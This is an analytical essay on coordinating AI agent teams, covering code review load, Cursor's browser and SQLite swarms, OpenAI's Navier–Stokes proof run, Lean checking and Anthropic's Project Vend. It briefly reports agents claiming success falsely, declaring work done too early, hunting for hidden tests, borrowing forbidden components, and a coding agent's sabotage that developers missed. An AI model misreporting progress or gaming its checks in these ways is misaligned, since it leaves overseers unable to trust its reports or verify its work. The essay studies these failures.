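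Official approvals can make people seem more involved in reviewing changes than they are. In October, 71 of the 263 changes that Bashi AI merged into its main code had valid approval only from Manji's account, and an agent had submitted all of those approvals. Manji had made the decision in some cases and left it to the agent in others, but nobody had recorded which.

Larger datasets also suggest that reviewers are under pressure. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) covers 22,000 developers and compares each team's periods of lowest and highest AI use. In the periods of highest use, developers completed 34% more tasks, but the median review took five times as long, 31% more pull requests were merged without any review, and production incidents per pull request more than tripled. Faros sells software for analysing engineering work, and its comparison can't prove AI caused these changes.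 Agents opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests on their own initiative, so the data mostly concern people who use AI to write code, not systems like Symphony.

Faros also found that the ratio of deleted to added code had risen to 9.6 times its earlier level. Developers may have been replacing bad AI code, but Faros acknowledges that they could also have been clearing out old code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found no explosion of rework in the 90 days after agents' code was merged into open-source projects with more than 100 GitHub stars. It does agree that review capacity is becoming the bottleneck.

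Many open-source projects seem to avoid the bottleneck by hardly reviewing the code. In a curated sample from *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), 57.7% of the merged pull requests from agents went through within six minutes. Those that received a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. However, developers may have checked the code before opening the pull requests.

Reviewers may also have become more careful. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that over half of agents' merged pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for human-written code. In 40% of cases, though, the only person who examined an agent's work was the developer who had asked for it, compared with 21.5% for human work. Whether agents' code gets more or less independent review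 than human code depends on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer.

The practitioners whose writing Agarwal and colleagues analysed also disagree about whether review is the bottleneck and whether people still need to do it. *The End of Code Review* (2026) proposes that agents do most of it and that people approve only high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture and code subject to regulation. Like the earlier arrangement in which people handle only the exceptions, this has the weakness that someone has to recognise which changes are exceptions. Some companies are already moving in this direction. In Faros' data, AI agents review 25% of pull requests, compared with none in its previous dataset.

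## Cursor's browser project: agents that plan and divide the work

In January 2026, the coding company Cursor reported an experiment in which its engineer Wilson Lin had a web browser built by a swarm, a large group of AI agents that exchange messages while working on a shared problem. The longest run lasted about a week. Nobody approved the plan or reviewed the changes while the agents worked. At OpenAI, people still approved the plan for a large project and reviewed most of the finished changes.

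According to *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), Lin chose a browser because it is very complicated, but public standards describe how it should behave and anyone can see whether a page looks right. The result is therefore easier to check than the heat-pump report, though the job is too large for anyone to list all the steps in advance.

### Twenty equal agents and one shared file

Lin began with a single agent, which planned the whole browser and then tried to build it. Lin writes in *Towards self-driving codebases* that the agent lost track of what it was doing and often reported success when it was nowhere near finished. But it wrote good code in small pieces, so using more agents seemed worth trying.

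The first group had no coordinator, because a plan made in advance seemed too rigid. Lin explains in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents had equal status and used a shared file to see what the others were doing and to claim tasks. An agent had to lock the file while updating it, so that two agents couldn't claim the same task. Some agents failed to release the lock, and others changed the file without locking it. Twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting.

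Lin then removed the locks and rejected an agent's update if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This worked better, but no agent was responsible for any large part of the browser, so they all avoided the hard tasks and made small, safe changes. They could work for a long time without making progress.

### Planners, workers and a judge

Next, Lin gave the agents different roles. A planner decided what to build, a lead agent assigned the tasks to workers, and a judge decided at the end of each round whether to start another. This solved many of the problems, but every round took as long as its slowest worker, and the plan couldn't change when a worker discovered something new.

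Lin therefore removed the judge and let the lead agent do the planning too. The lead agent also had to research, assign tasks, check on workers, review and merge their code, and decide when the job was finished. This was too much for it, and it started to pause at random, do the workers' tasks itself and declare the project complete too early.

The final design divides the coordinator's role among many agents. A root planner is responsible for the whole browser and writes no code. It can give part of the job, such as page layout, to a subplanner, which can divide that part again. Each worker does one task on its own copy of the code, without contacting other workers. It then sends its planner a note on what it did and any problems it found, which the planner uses to decide what to do next.

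For a while, one agent also checked and merged everyone's work. With hundreds of workers, it became a bottleneck, as human reviewers can with Symphony, and Lin removed it. Lin's first post describes a judge at the end of each cycle, but the later account does not include one in the final design. The planners instead decided what still needed doing. The agents could also use the Rust programming language's strict compiler to catch mistakes, and could compare screenshots of their browser with reference images.

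### A week without intervention

At the peak, about 2,000 agents worked at once on several large machines. They made up to 1,000 commits (saved changes to the shared code) per hour. Lin says the result was over a million lines of code. The experiments as a whole used trillions of tokens. People could stop the agents during a run but couldn't steer them.

The browser worked to some extent. Willison watched it open pages from GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN, and found them usable, if a little slow. An agent had disabled the browser's unfinished code for running JavaScript, which makes pages interactive. Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, quotes a Cursor engineer who wouldn't yet replace Chrome with Cursor's browser.

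The agents worked this fast partly because Lin let them make mistakes. When every commit had to be free of errors, one typo could halt all the work because many agents rushed to fix it and got in each other's way. When Lin allowed small errors, other agents soon fixed them, and the error rate stayed roughly constant. But the newest version of the code may rarely be free of errors, so Lin recommends a final round of repairs before any release.

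People also did important work between runs. The early instructions told the agents to implement the web standards, and the agents spent time on obscure features that few pages use. The instructions didn't mention speed or which existing software the agents could borrow, so Lin had to add both. One early version had a structure that could never have supported a complete browser, and Lin blames the original specification. The project as a whole wasn't autonomous, even though each run was, because a person looked at what the agents had built and changed the goal. This is close to what Drexler means by guidance from outside the main loop.

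### What outside programmers found

In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, a programmer writing as embedding-shapes (2026) reports getting 34 errors when trying to compile the published code. None of the last 100 commits compiled cleanly. In a discussion posted by lumpa, Willison replied that the agents had been compiling the project all along.

Both could be right. The project has nearly 30,000 commits from about three weeks, or roughly 60 an hour. At that rate, 100 commits may cover less than two hours in which the agents were still fixing errors. Even so, Cursor published the code without the final repairs Lin recommends and without instructions for running it.

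Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, described the browser's rendering engine, the part that turns code into a visible page, as built from scratch. nindalf, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, pointed out that it relied on existing software to read web pages and run JavaScript. Lin later agreed that the agents had borrowed some parts they should have written. One agent had added a ready-made JavaScript engine rather than wait for the agents that were building one.

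The code the agents did write also drew criticism. Gregory Terzian, who helps maintain the browser engine Servo, told Lin that the code was a "tangle of spaghetti" and that its central loop didn't follow the web standards. Briefly's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale* quotes the developer Oliver Medhurst, who was impressed that the agents could manage so much code at all, but said Servo and another engine, Ladybird, do much more with about a million lines each.

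A few days later, Willison (2026) described a basic but solid renderer that one engineer had built with one agent in three days, using 20,000 lines of code, a fiftieth of what Cursor's swarm had written. The projects had different aims, as Cursor mainly wanted to learn how to run a swarm. But the comparison suggests that a human coordinator with a single agent could still get a similar result for far less money.

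### The second swarm

Cursor nevertheless offered agents based on this research to paying customers in February 2026 (*Expanding our long-running agents research preview*). By the summer, The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* described fleets of agents as a core product.

In July, Lin conceded in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that the browser "fell far short of polished software" and reported a better test. Cursor gave its old and new swarms the 835-page manual of the database program SQLite and told them to build the program from it, without the original code or internet access. It then scored the results on a test it hadn't told the swarms about, made up of millions of database queries with known answers.

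After four hours, the new swarm scored between 73% and 85%, depending on the models it used, and every version later reached 100%. The old swarm scored between 11% and 77%, apart from one run that Cursor had to pause. In that run, the old swarm used the model Grok 4.5 and made 68,000 commits in about two hours, roughly 70 times the new swarm's pace. But it produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts, in which agents had made incompatible changes to the same code, while the new swarm had fewer than 1,000 in four hours. With another set of models, both swarms eventually reached 100%, but the old one wrote 64,305 lines of code to get there and the new one wrote 9,908.

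The old planners often solved the same problem twice in different ways. The new ones must make design decisions themselves, record them in shared documents and ensure no two subplanners decide the same question. A separate agent resolves merge conflicts, which brings back part of a job Lin removed from the first swarm. Several AI reviewers also check the work, each with different information. Lin suspects the reviewers helped a lot, but Cursor made all these changes together, so it's hard to know which mattered most.

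The test checks whether queries return the right answers, but a database also has to be fast and keep its data when the power fails. It therefore doesn't show that AI successfully rewrote SQLite, though *Cursor Rewrites SQLite* (2026) notes that quite a few people concluded this. Lin thought the code looked great at first glance but hadn't analysed it in depth.

The run cost $10,565 when GPT-5.5 did everything, and $1,339 when Claude Opus 4.8 planned and a cheaper model did the work. The cost fell by almost 90% because cheaper models can follow detailed instructions from a good planner. Planning accounted for about 11% of the cost in the first case and 69% in the second.

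### When a central coordinator helps

Cursor sells coding agents and compared only a few designs. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran a more controlled study with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave a single agent and four kinds of team the same tools and total computing budget. In an independent team, the agents work separately and nobody compares their answers. In a decentralised team, they debate as equals. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns and checks the work. A hybrid team also has an orchestrator, but its workers can talk to each other.

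The orchestrator's value depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Success with one agent | Success with a centralised team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% |
| Finding information online | 31.8% | 31.9% | 0% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50% |

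In financial analysis, one agent could read a company's filings while others studied its operations and news about it, and the orchestrator combined their findings. Crafting an object in Minecraft is a short sequence of steps that a single agent could complete in three turns, but the orchestrator had one agent look up the recipe, another check the materials and a third make the object. The extra messages used up computation that the agents needed for thinking.

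Averaged over all six tasks, the teams compare as follows:

| Structure | Extra turns compared with one agent | Success rate | Spread of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | – | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent | 58% | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 263% | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 285% | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 515% | 45.2% | 5.1 |

A central orchestrator almost quadrupled the number of turns and left the average success rate about the same. The last column, which seems to favour central coordination, estimates how much extra work the agents' errors caused, not how many tasks they failed. Counted by failed tasks, the teams' error rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's, even for the team that scored 17.2. The error scores also didn't help predict success once Kim and colleagues accounted for their other measurements.

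They also found that adding agents tends to make results worse when a single agent already succeeds more than about 45% of the time. If that holds, better models will need less coordination on jobs of this size. The evidence is suggestive at best. The rule fitted 15 of 16 combinations of model and task on the two programming benchmarks, but the effect isn't statistically significant once the analysis accounts for there being only six benchmarks (p = 0.105).

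Kim and colleagues then tried three newer models on the online search task. The best team raised GPT-5.2's success rate only from 45% to 48%, but Gemini 3 Pro's from 36% to 50%. For each of the three models, their formula wrongly predicted that the hybrid team would do best.

Later work disagrees about how large a team can usefully be. Kim and colleagues think that on a fixed budget, teams of more than three or four agents leave each agent too little for its own reasoning. *AgentFugue* (2026) reports that the quality of each agent's work stops improving at around five agents, and *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds that agents building applications use the fewest tokens each in teams of about eight. But *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) reports gains up to 128 agents, which share findings in a common store and have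 no central coordinator. It attributes the earlier limits to agents having to read too much. A rival system that sent every result through one coordinator lost more than half its score when agents dropped out 20% of the time.

Calling an agent the coordinator doesn't achieve much by itself. Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, ran 1,902 small programming projects with teams of up to 16 agents. Teams in which one agent's prompt named it the coordinator were not reliably more successful. Cursor's planners had real control because workers could do only the tasks that planners created.

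### Twenty parts that all have to be right

A coordinator who checks the work can still make a large difference when a job has many parts. Suppose each of the 20 chapters in the heat-pump report has a 98% chance of being right, and the comparison between countries is right only if all of them are. If the errors are independent, the chance of that is 0.98^20, or 67%. A coordinator who catches and corrects half the errors raises each chapter's chance to 99%, and the whole report's to 0.99^20, or 82%. In general, the chance is

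(1 − e(1 − d))^n

where n is the number of parts, e is the error rate of each part and d is the share of errors that the coordinator catches.

A second reviewer who independently catches half of the errors the first one misses raises the chance that the report is right from 82% to 90%. The chance stays at 82% if the second reviewer misses exactly the same errors as the first. If the first reviewer, working alone, also spoils one correct chapter in 100, the chance falls to 67%, the same as with no checking.

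So an AI coordinator checks as well as a person if it catches as many errors and doesn't introduce more. How many it catches depends on the kind of error. In Kim and colleagues' study, a central orchestrator cut omissions by about 67% but numerical errors by only 24%. If it caught the same shares in the 20-chapter report, the chance of a correct report would be 88% if the errors were all omissions and 74% if they were all numerical. People are also far from perfect at checking, as the developers showed when they missed the sabotage in their coding agent's work.

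People also can't check everything as fast as a swarm of agents produces it. If each commit took 10 minutes to review, Cursor's browser project would have needed 167 reviewers at its peak. Automatic checks are clearly better for errors that a compiler or a test can detect.

AI reviewers are less dependable when they share the workers' weaknesses. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that groups of large models agree almost completely and correct very few errors, while smaller models stay more independent. A more capable AI coordinator may therefore be less likely to disagree with its workers. Cursor tried reviewers based on different models for this reason, and Lin found that no single kind of review caught everything.

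Some errors come from shared decisions that no worker is assigned to make. Destefanis and Aste split an eight-step calculation among the eight agents in each of ten teams. All ten teams failed because they never settled whether to round at every step or only at the end. Every team discussed it, but no agent was responsible for deciding. An AI coordinator with the authority to choose could have prevented the disagreement, though it might not have known which kind of rounding the client wanted.

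The hardest errors to catch are in the instructions. An AI reviewer that compares the browser with Lin's original request would find nothing wrong with borrowed software, because the request didn't forbid it, but Lin could see that the result wasn't what Cursor had wanted. Workers can also fool a reviewer if they know how it will judge them. When Destefanis and Aste replaced the hidden tests with decoys, their agents went looking for the tests in about four fifths of the runs, although nobody had told them to.

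In the SQLite experiment, Cursor's staff still read the code after each run to look for cheating, and they paused the run that was going badly. They checked each run rather than each of its thousands of commits, so people can keep doing these checks even when the agents work much faster.

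## The Navier–Stokes proof: a directed swarm and a two-person team

Mathematics should suit AI coordinators better than software does, because a computer can confirm that a proof is correct by checking every step. Tests give less certainty about software, since a database program can answer every test query correctly and still lose its data when the power fails.

In the summer of 2026, two groups used AI to answer closely related questions about how fluids move. Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, directed several AI models themselves. OpenAI ran a swarm of about 10,000 agents, and its staff made only a few large decisions while the agents worked.

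### Can a smooth flow break down?

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. For an incompressible fluid, the main equation is

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

where u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (internal friction) and f is any force from outside. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side adds up everything that pushes on it. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, which they call a blowup. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for a solution. No real fluid can move infinitely fast, so a blowup is a place where the equations stop describing fluids. It has little practical importance.

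If ν is zero, the fluid has no friction and the equations become the simpler Euler equations. If f is zero, nothing pushes the fluid from outside, and the problem is "unforced". The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, and settling any one of them solves it. A and B require a proof that unforced flows always stay smooth, while C and D require an example of a breakdown and allow a smooth outside force.

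The force f makes a breakdown easier to construct, because a mathematician can choose a flow that blows up and then solve the equation for f. But f usually stops being smooth when the flow blows up. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, mathematicians in Spain, spent years on this approach while almost everyone else used different ones. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, by 2023 they had constructed a blowup for a version of the Euler equations, but with a force that wasn't smooth enough for the prize.

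The mathematician Tao (2026) explains that their method builds the flow in layers. They add a small, fast ripple to an existing flow, which amplifies it exponentially until the ripple takes over. That ripple then amplifies an even finer one, and so on. If each stage takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many stages fit into a finite time (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2), and the flow blows up at the end of that time.

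### A slow year and a fast August

Buckmaster and Alpöge took up this method as a private project about a year before they had a result, using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* reports that progress was slow until August 15, when they found a blowup for the Euler equations. The force was smooth, which Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa hadn't managed. By August 22, they had verified the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

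The two mathematicians set the goal and chose the method, and the models did much of the work of extending it. Buckmaster thought the most important thing about the results was that a mathematician and a language model could now do this in a month.

### Eighty-eight hours at OpenAI

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a much larger effort. Since August 28, the company had been training a model that it calls significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. On September 1, its researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and they set the new model to work on all the open ones and a few other important questions. The agents worked in groups and could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their own group.

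The staff gave versions A and B of the Navier–Stokes problem to some groups and C and D to others. They also set some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents surprised them by solving one of these, the unforced Euler problem, in about 50 hours. The staff then decided Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents over from the other Millennium problems, showed them the Euler solution, and switched to a further-trained version of the model when it became available. Later, they had Codex collect the most useful insights from each group and used these to guide the others.

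One of the groups that received such guidance found the proof on September 5, 88 hours after the first agents started. The flow in the proof is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches as it speeds up. Several terms in the equation grow without limit but cancel so precisely that the remaining force stays smooth. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and verify it.

| What OpenAI's staff did | Part of the coordinator's role |
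|---|---|
| Chose the problems, including easier ones | Setting the goal |
| Gave different versions to different groups | Decomposition |
| Encouraged the groups to try different approaches | Decomposition |
| Recognised what the Euler result meant for Navier–Stokes | Judging the result and setting a new goal |
| Moved agents over from other problems | Dispatch |
| Switched to a newer model | Dispatch |
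| Had Codex pass ideas between groups | Integration, mostly by AI |

People therefore contributed to all five parts of the role, but they dealt with whole groups rather than single agents. In *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, Metz quotes OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts comparing the staff to a bumble bee "cross-pollinating across different groups". Before OpenAI published its account, Scientific American had reported Buckmaster's allegation that the company finished the job with a single prompt. The actual run involved more direction than that, mostly strategic choices of the kind Drexler expects people to keep.

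It's hard to tell how much these choices mattered, because OpenAI didn't run a second swarm without them. Giving out all four versions was sensible, since nobody had to guess in advance whether flows could blow up. Moving the agents probably mattered too. The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems, including about 130 billion on Navier–Stokes, which would presumably have received fewer without the change of target. But the decision to move them may not have needed a person, since a program could have followed a simple rule, such as moving agents to any problem whose easier version has just been solved.

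### What nobody at OpenAI decided

The agents in a group decided for themselves which ideas to pursue, which to drop and what to tell each other. They also had to combine their partial results into one argument and recognise when it was complete. Under the earlier assumptions, one person can keep 4.75 agents busy, so 10,000 agents would need about 2,100 human coordinators.

The agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving the Navier–Stokes problem. At ten seconds each, a person would need 7,500 hours to read them all. That would take about 85 people reading without a break for the whole 88 hours, not counting any time to make decisions.

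Cursor's first swarm also had agents of equal status who organised themselves, and it got stuck because they avoided the hard tasks. OpenAI had a much better model, which may be enough to explain the difference. But looking for a proof also needs less coordination than building a browser. A browser needs all its main parts to work, while a search succeeds if any one approach does. If n approaches each have a chance p of working, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

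1 − (1 − p)^n

If 100 different approaches each have a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87%. But copies of the same model tend to produce the same ideas. If the 100 attempts amount to only ten different approaches, the chance falls to 18%. Encouraging different approaches could therefore have been one of the staff's most useful contributions, although it took them very little time.

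This argument covers finding an approach but not carrying it out. Once a group has chosen an approach, every step of the proof has to be right, just as every chapter of the heat-pump report has to be. OpenAI's paper is 166 pages long, and no person coordinated the agents that worked out its argument. Because the finished proof contains no errors, it is better evidence than Cursor's browser that AI can handle integration.

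### Mollick changes his mind

For a year, the management professor Ethan Mollick had been writing that people would have to design how agents work together, much as they design companies. In October 2026, he said in his newsletter One Useful Thing that he had been wrong. He now sees organising work as "just one more thing AI can learn to do".

The Navier–Stokes run was Mollick's main example. OpenAI chose the goals, but he calls the run's coordination structure "remarkably thin", with a few groups, one change of direction, and Codex passing the best ideas around. He explains this with the Bitter Lesson, an observation from AI research that better learning systems with more computing power tend to beat rules people have carefully designed. He also argues that much of management exists because employees have their own goals, keep information to themselves, and need time and effort to communicate,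 while agents don't compete for promotions and exchange messages quickly.

Mollick is probably right that most organisations won't need to draw detailed charts for their agents. His claim is weaker for agents that run on less capable models. Only three months earlier, Cursor's staff had redesigned their swarm so that its agents made far fewer conflicting changes.

His own experience with a smaller team is also mixed. When he asked Codex for ideas for his next post, it created three agents. When he described teams of brainstormers, researchers and readers in a few sentences, it created thirteen. The description took little effort but changed how the agents organised the work. He doesn't say whether thirteen agents produced better ideas than three, so it's unclear whether the human design helped.

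Mollick thinks AI is still too limited to replace large amounts of human work, and he doesn't know how well self-organising agents would handle the long, unglamorous tasks that fill most of an organisation's time. He also assumes that people will keep guiding agents in the right direction. Agents have sometimes organised themselves in ways their developers did not want.

### Why the two efforts weren't a fair race

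OpenAI's swarm and the two-person team were solving different problems, so the swarm did not do in four days what the pair couldn't do in a year. Two months later, the pair had a stronger result than OpenAI's.

| Equations | With a smooth outside force | Without an outside force |
|---|---|---|
| Euler | Buckmaster and Alpöge, August | OpenAI, September |
| Navier–Stokes | OpenAI, September | Alpöge and Buckmaster, November |

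OpenAI also had a better model and far more computing power. Its executives put the cost of solving the problem at "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculates that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, the tokens for Navier–Stokes alone would cost $6.5 million, although OpenAI's own costs were probably different. Even a professor who is very good at coordinating AI models can't normally spend that much on one theorem.

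The rumour also helped OpenAI by encouraging it to try. A company is more willing to spend millions of dollars on a problem when it believes somebody else has just solved it. The pair hadn't in fact solved a Millennium problem, and the rumour had grown out of their work on the Euler equations.

The dispute that followed concerns who chose the method. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had pursued a direction it learned about from the pair's work. If it had, outside mathematicians would deserve part of the credit for the swarm's success. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the work before the pair published it. It can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, though it considers this unlikely. OpenAI also says it gave the agents all four versions, which suggests that it didn't single out a forced blowup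 at the start.

Both groups relied heavily on a strategy that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa developed, according to Quanta Magazine, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company's approach appeared to differ from Buckmaster and Alpöge's. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told the magazine that the two Spanish mathematicians were the heroes of the story. The 88 hours don't include the years they spent developing the strategy.

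Nobody has run a fair test, which would give the same model, budget and problem to a swarm with human coordinators and to one without. The two efforts do show that AI can coordinate thousands of agents within a large mathematical project, and that two people directing AI models could still produce results at the frontier of the field. But the pair's later success doesn't show how much they contributed and how much the models did. Tao says the November work also involved heavy use of AI.

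### How Lean replaced the human checker

Mathematicians normally trust a new proof after other mathematicians have read it. At two hours per page, a referee would need about eight working weeks to read OpenAI's 166 pages, and might still miss an error.

With Lean, an AI can rewrite the argument as code, and a small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the code or how many attempts failed before it. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone can run the check on OpenAI's published code, so nobody has to rely on the company's word that the mathematics is correct.

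Lean has been around for years, but translating a proof into it used to take far too long. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, starts from an estimate made in 2005 that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook takes 40 hours. Research papers are much denser, so he supposes that they take 20 times as long:

40 × 20 × 166 = 132,800 person-hours

GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours. The comparison is rough, since the factor of 20 is a guess and the 17 hours are elapsed time, not the agents' combined working time. Even so, it would take about 7,800 people, dividing the work perfectly, to do 132,800 hours of work in 17 hours.

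Cheap formal checking removes the bottleneck that human review created in software. In the earlier retry calculation, the AI coordinator had the advantage when checks were free, and formal checking comes close to that. But OpenAI used Lean to verify the finished proof, and its account doesn't mention formal checks during the 88 hours. The agents apparently had to judge most of their unfinished ideas themselves, so the case is also some evidence that AI can judge work in progress.

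A bug in Lean could in principle let a false proof through, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. In November, Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean code. No person could have read it all, so having several versions of the kernel mattered. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that mathematicians verified every step with several checkers.

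People still have to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one they wanted to prove. Suppose the formal statement of the Navier–Stokes problem left out the condition that the force must stay smooth. An AI could then choose a flow that blows up, solve the equation for the force and produce a valid proof of something nearly worthless, and Lean would accept it. To catch the omission, someone who knows the subject has to read the statement and its definitions, which is much less work than reading the proof.

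Even a correct translation doesn't show that the problem was the right one to solve. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem as the Clay Institute had written it, but its solution used an outside force. Most experts think of the problem without one, and Scientific American expected some of them to regard the solution as a loophole. A formal check couldn't have shown that many mathematicians wanted an unforced proof, which came in November.

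### Making the proofs readable

Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read". Lean confirmed within a week that the mathematics was right, but he and Alpöge then had to work through it step by step to understand it and explain it to others. More than two weeks later, they still hadn't finished.

When they learned that OpenAI knew of their progress, they felt they had to publish early. On September 7, they released rough drafts of three papers totalling about 245 pages. Buckmaster apologised for the writing and said that one of the papers could "only be described as AI slop". OpenAI announced its own proof the next morning.

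Competition didn't take away the pair's role as coordinators in this case, but it did cut short the work they thought most needed people. Mathematicians have a custom that protects such work. Understanding AI explains that they consider it bad form to hear of someone's promising early results and then race to finish first, because otherwise everyone would have to keep unfinished work secret. OpenAI's swarm could finish a proof in less time than the pair needed to write theirs up properly, so the custom matters more than it used to.

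With Matei Coiculescu, the pair later published a readable proof that unforced Euler flows can blow up, which showed what the extra time was for. *Finite-Time Singularity Formation for the Three-Dimensional Euler Equations* (Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu, 2026) explains in its introduction that each new wave must both grow and turn so that it can amplify the next one. It then describes how to correct each wave's errors without adding a force, by fixing where every particle of the fluid should end up and choosing the starting velocity that takes it there. A mathematician can try these ideas on another equation, which would be very hard to do with several thousand lines of code.

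Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks the November results by how far people have digested them, with the Euler proof first. The Navier–Stokes proof follows a clear general strategy but still needs a proper write-up. The Riemann proof exists only as code, and Tao expects it to take some time to digest. He also told Metz that solving a problem is instructive in itself, and compared leaving it to AI with having machines lift the weights at the gym.

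In *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less*, the economist Filipe Campante says he thinks that people who can explain such proofs will become more valuable. He supports this with an experiment on readers of a German newspaper. After trying to tell real pictures from AI-generated ones, they trusted the newspaper less but visited it more, because a fairly reliable source had become harder to replace. The comparison seems reasonable as long as AI explanations remain poor. But it is weak evidence about what happens once models can write a clear introduction themselves, and newspaper readers may behave differently from mathematicians.

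But coordinators can do their part without understanding the whole result. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis and steered the work towards a simpler version he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. He admitted he wasn't yet an expert in those parts and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

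## Anthropic's shop: an AI manager over an AI shopkeeper

In 2025, Anthropic put an AI manager in charge of an AI shopkeeper built on the same model. The manager had to make decisions such as which customers deserved a refund. A computer can check a proof as soon as someone writes it in Lean, but a manager can't check a refund decision in advance using the shop's accounts, which only show later whether the shop made money.

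### A month of tungsten cubes

Anthropic ran the experiment with Andon Labs, a company that evaluates the safety of AI systems. In the first phase, in early 2025, they let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The AI shopkeeper, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers' messages, while people from Andon Labs restocked the shop.

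According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claudius was good at finding suppliers but lost money. An employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very heavy metal, and others soon wanted metal cubes too. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost and sold them at a loss. It passed up an offer of $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount. When one of them pointed out that they made up 99% of its customers, Claudius announced it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

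Anthropic wouldn't have hired Claudius to run a real vending business, but it thought AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon" because better tools and models could fix many of these faults. Like Gwern, it expected that an AI manager wouldn't have to be perfect, only competitive with people at a lower cost in some cases.

### What the manager changed

For the second phase, Anthropic moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, gave it better tools and put a second agent, the "chief executive" Seymour Cash, above it. Claudius reported to Seymour on a private channel. Seymour set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss. In one message, it told Claudius that every financial decision needed its approval and that no price could have a margin below 50%. (The same message gave the remaining gap to the quarter's revenue target, and was wrong by $64.)

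Anthropic wanted the manager, Seymour, to stop Claudius from giving discounts and free items. *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's report on this phase, says discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half after Seymour arrived, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to be lenient with a customer and approved about eight times as many.

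Most of the requests could have been reasonable, so an approval rate of 89% isn't bad in itself. The larger concern is that a refund costs more than a discount. If a shop sells an item for $20, a 25% discount costs it $5 and a full refund costs it $20. A shop that granted 100 discounts and 10 refunds a month would give up $700. With 80% fewer discounts and three times as many refunds, it would give up $100 on discounts and $600 on refunds, again $700 in total. These numbers are invented, but a manager could meet its target for discounts in this way without saving any money.

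The business did improve. It expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare as the second phase went on. Anthropic thinks this may have happened despite the manager.

### Why the checklists helped more

Anthropic gives much of the credit to fixed procedures. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius now had to look up the price and delivery time before answering. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. The new inventory system always showed what Claudius had paid for each item, and payment links let it collect the money before it placed an order. A third agent designed and ordered T-shirts and other merchandise. It also helped, probably because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's.

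This is Anthropic's judgement of what mattered, and it would be hard to confirm. During the second phase, the company kept changing the setup, the models improved, and employees grew tired of pressing Claudius for deals. Anthropic also had no comparison shop with the same tools but without a manager.

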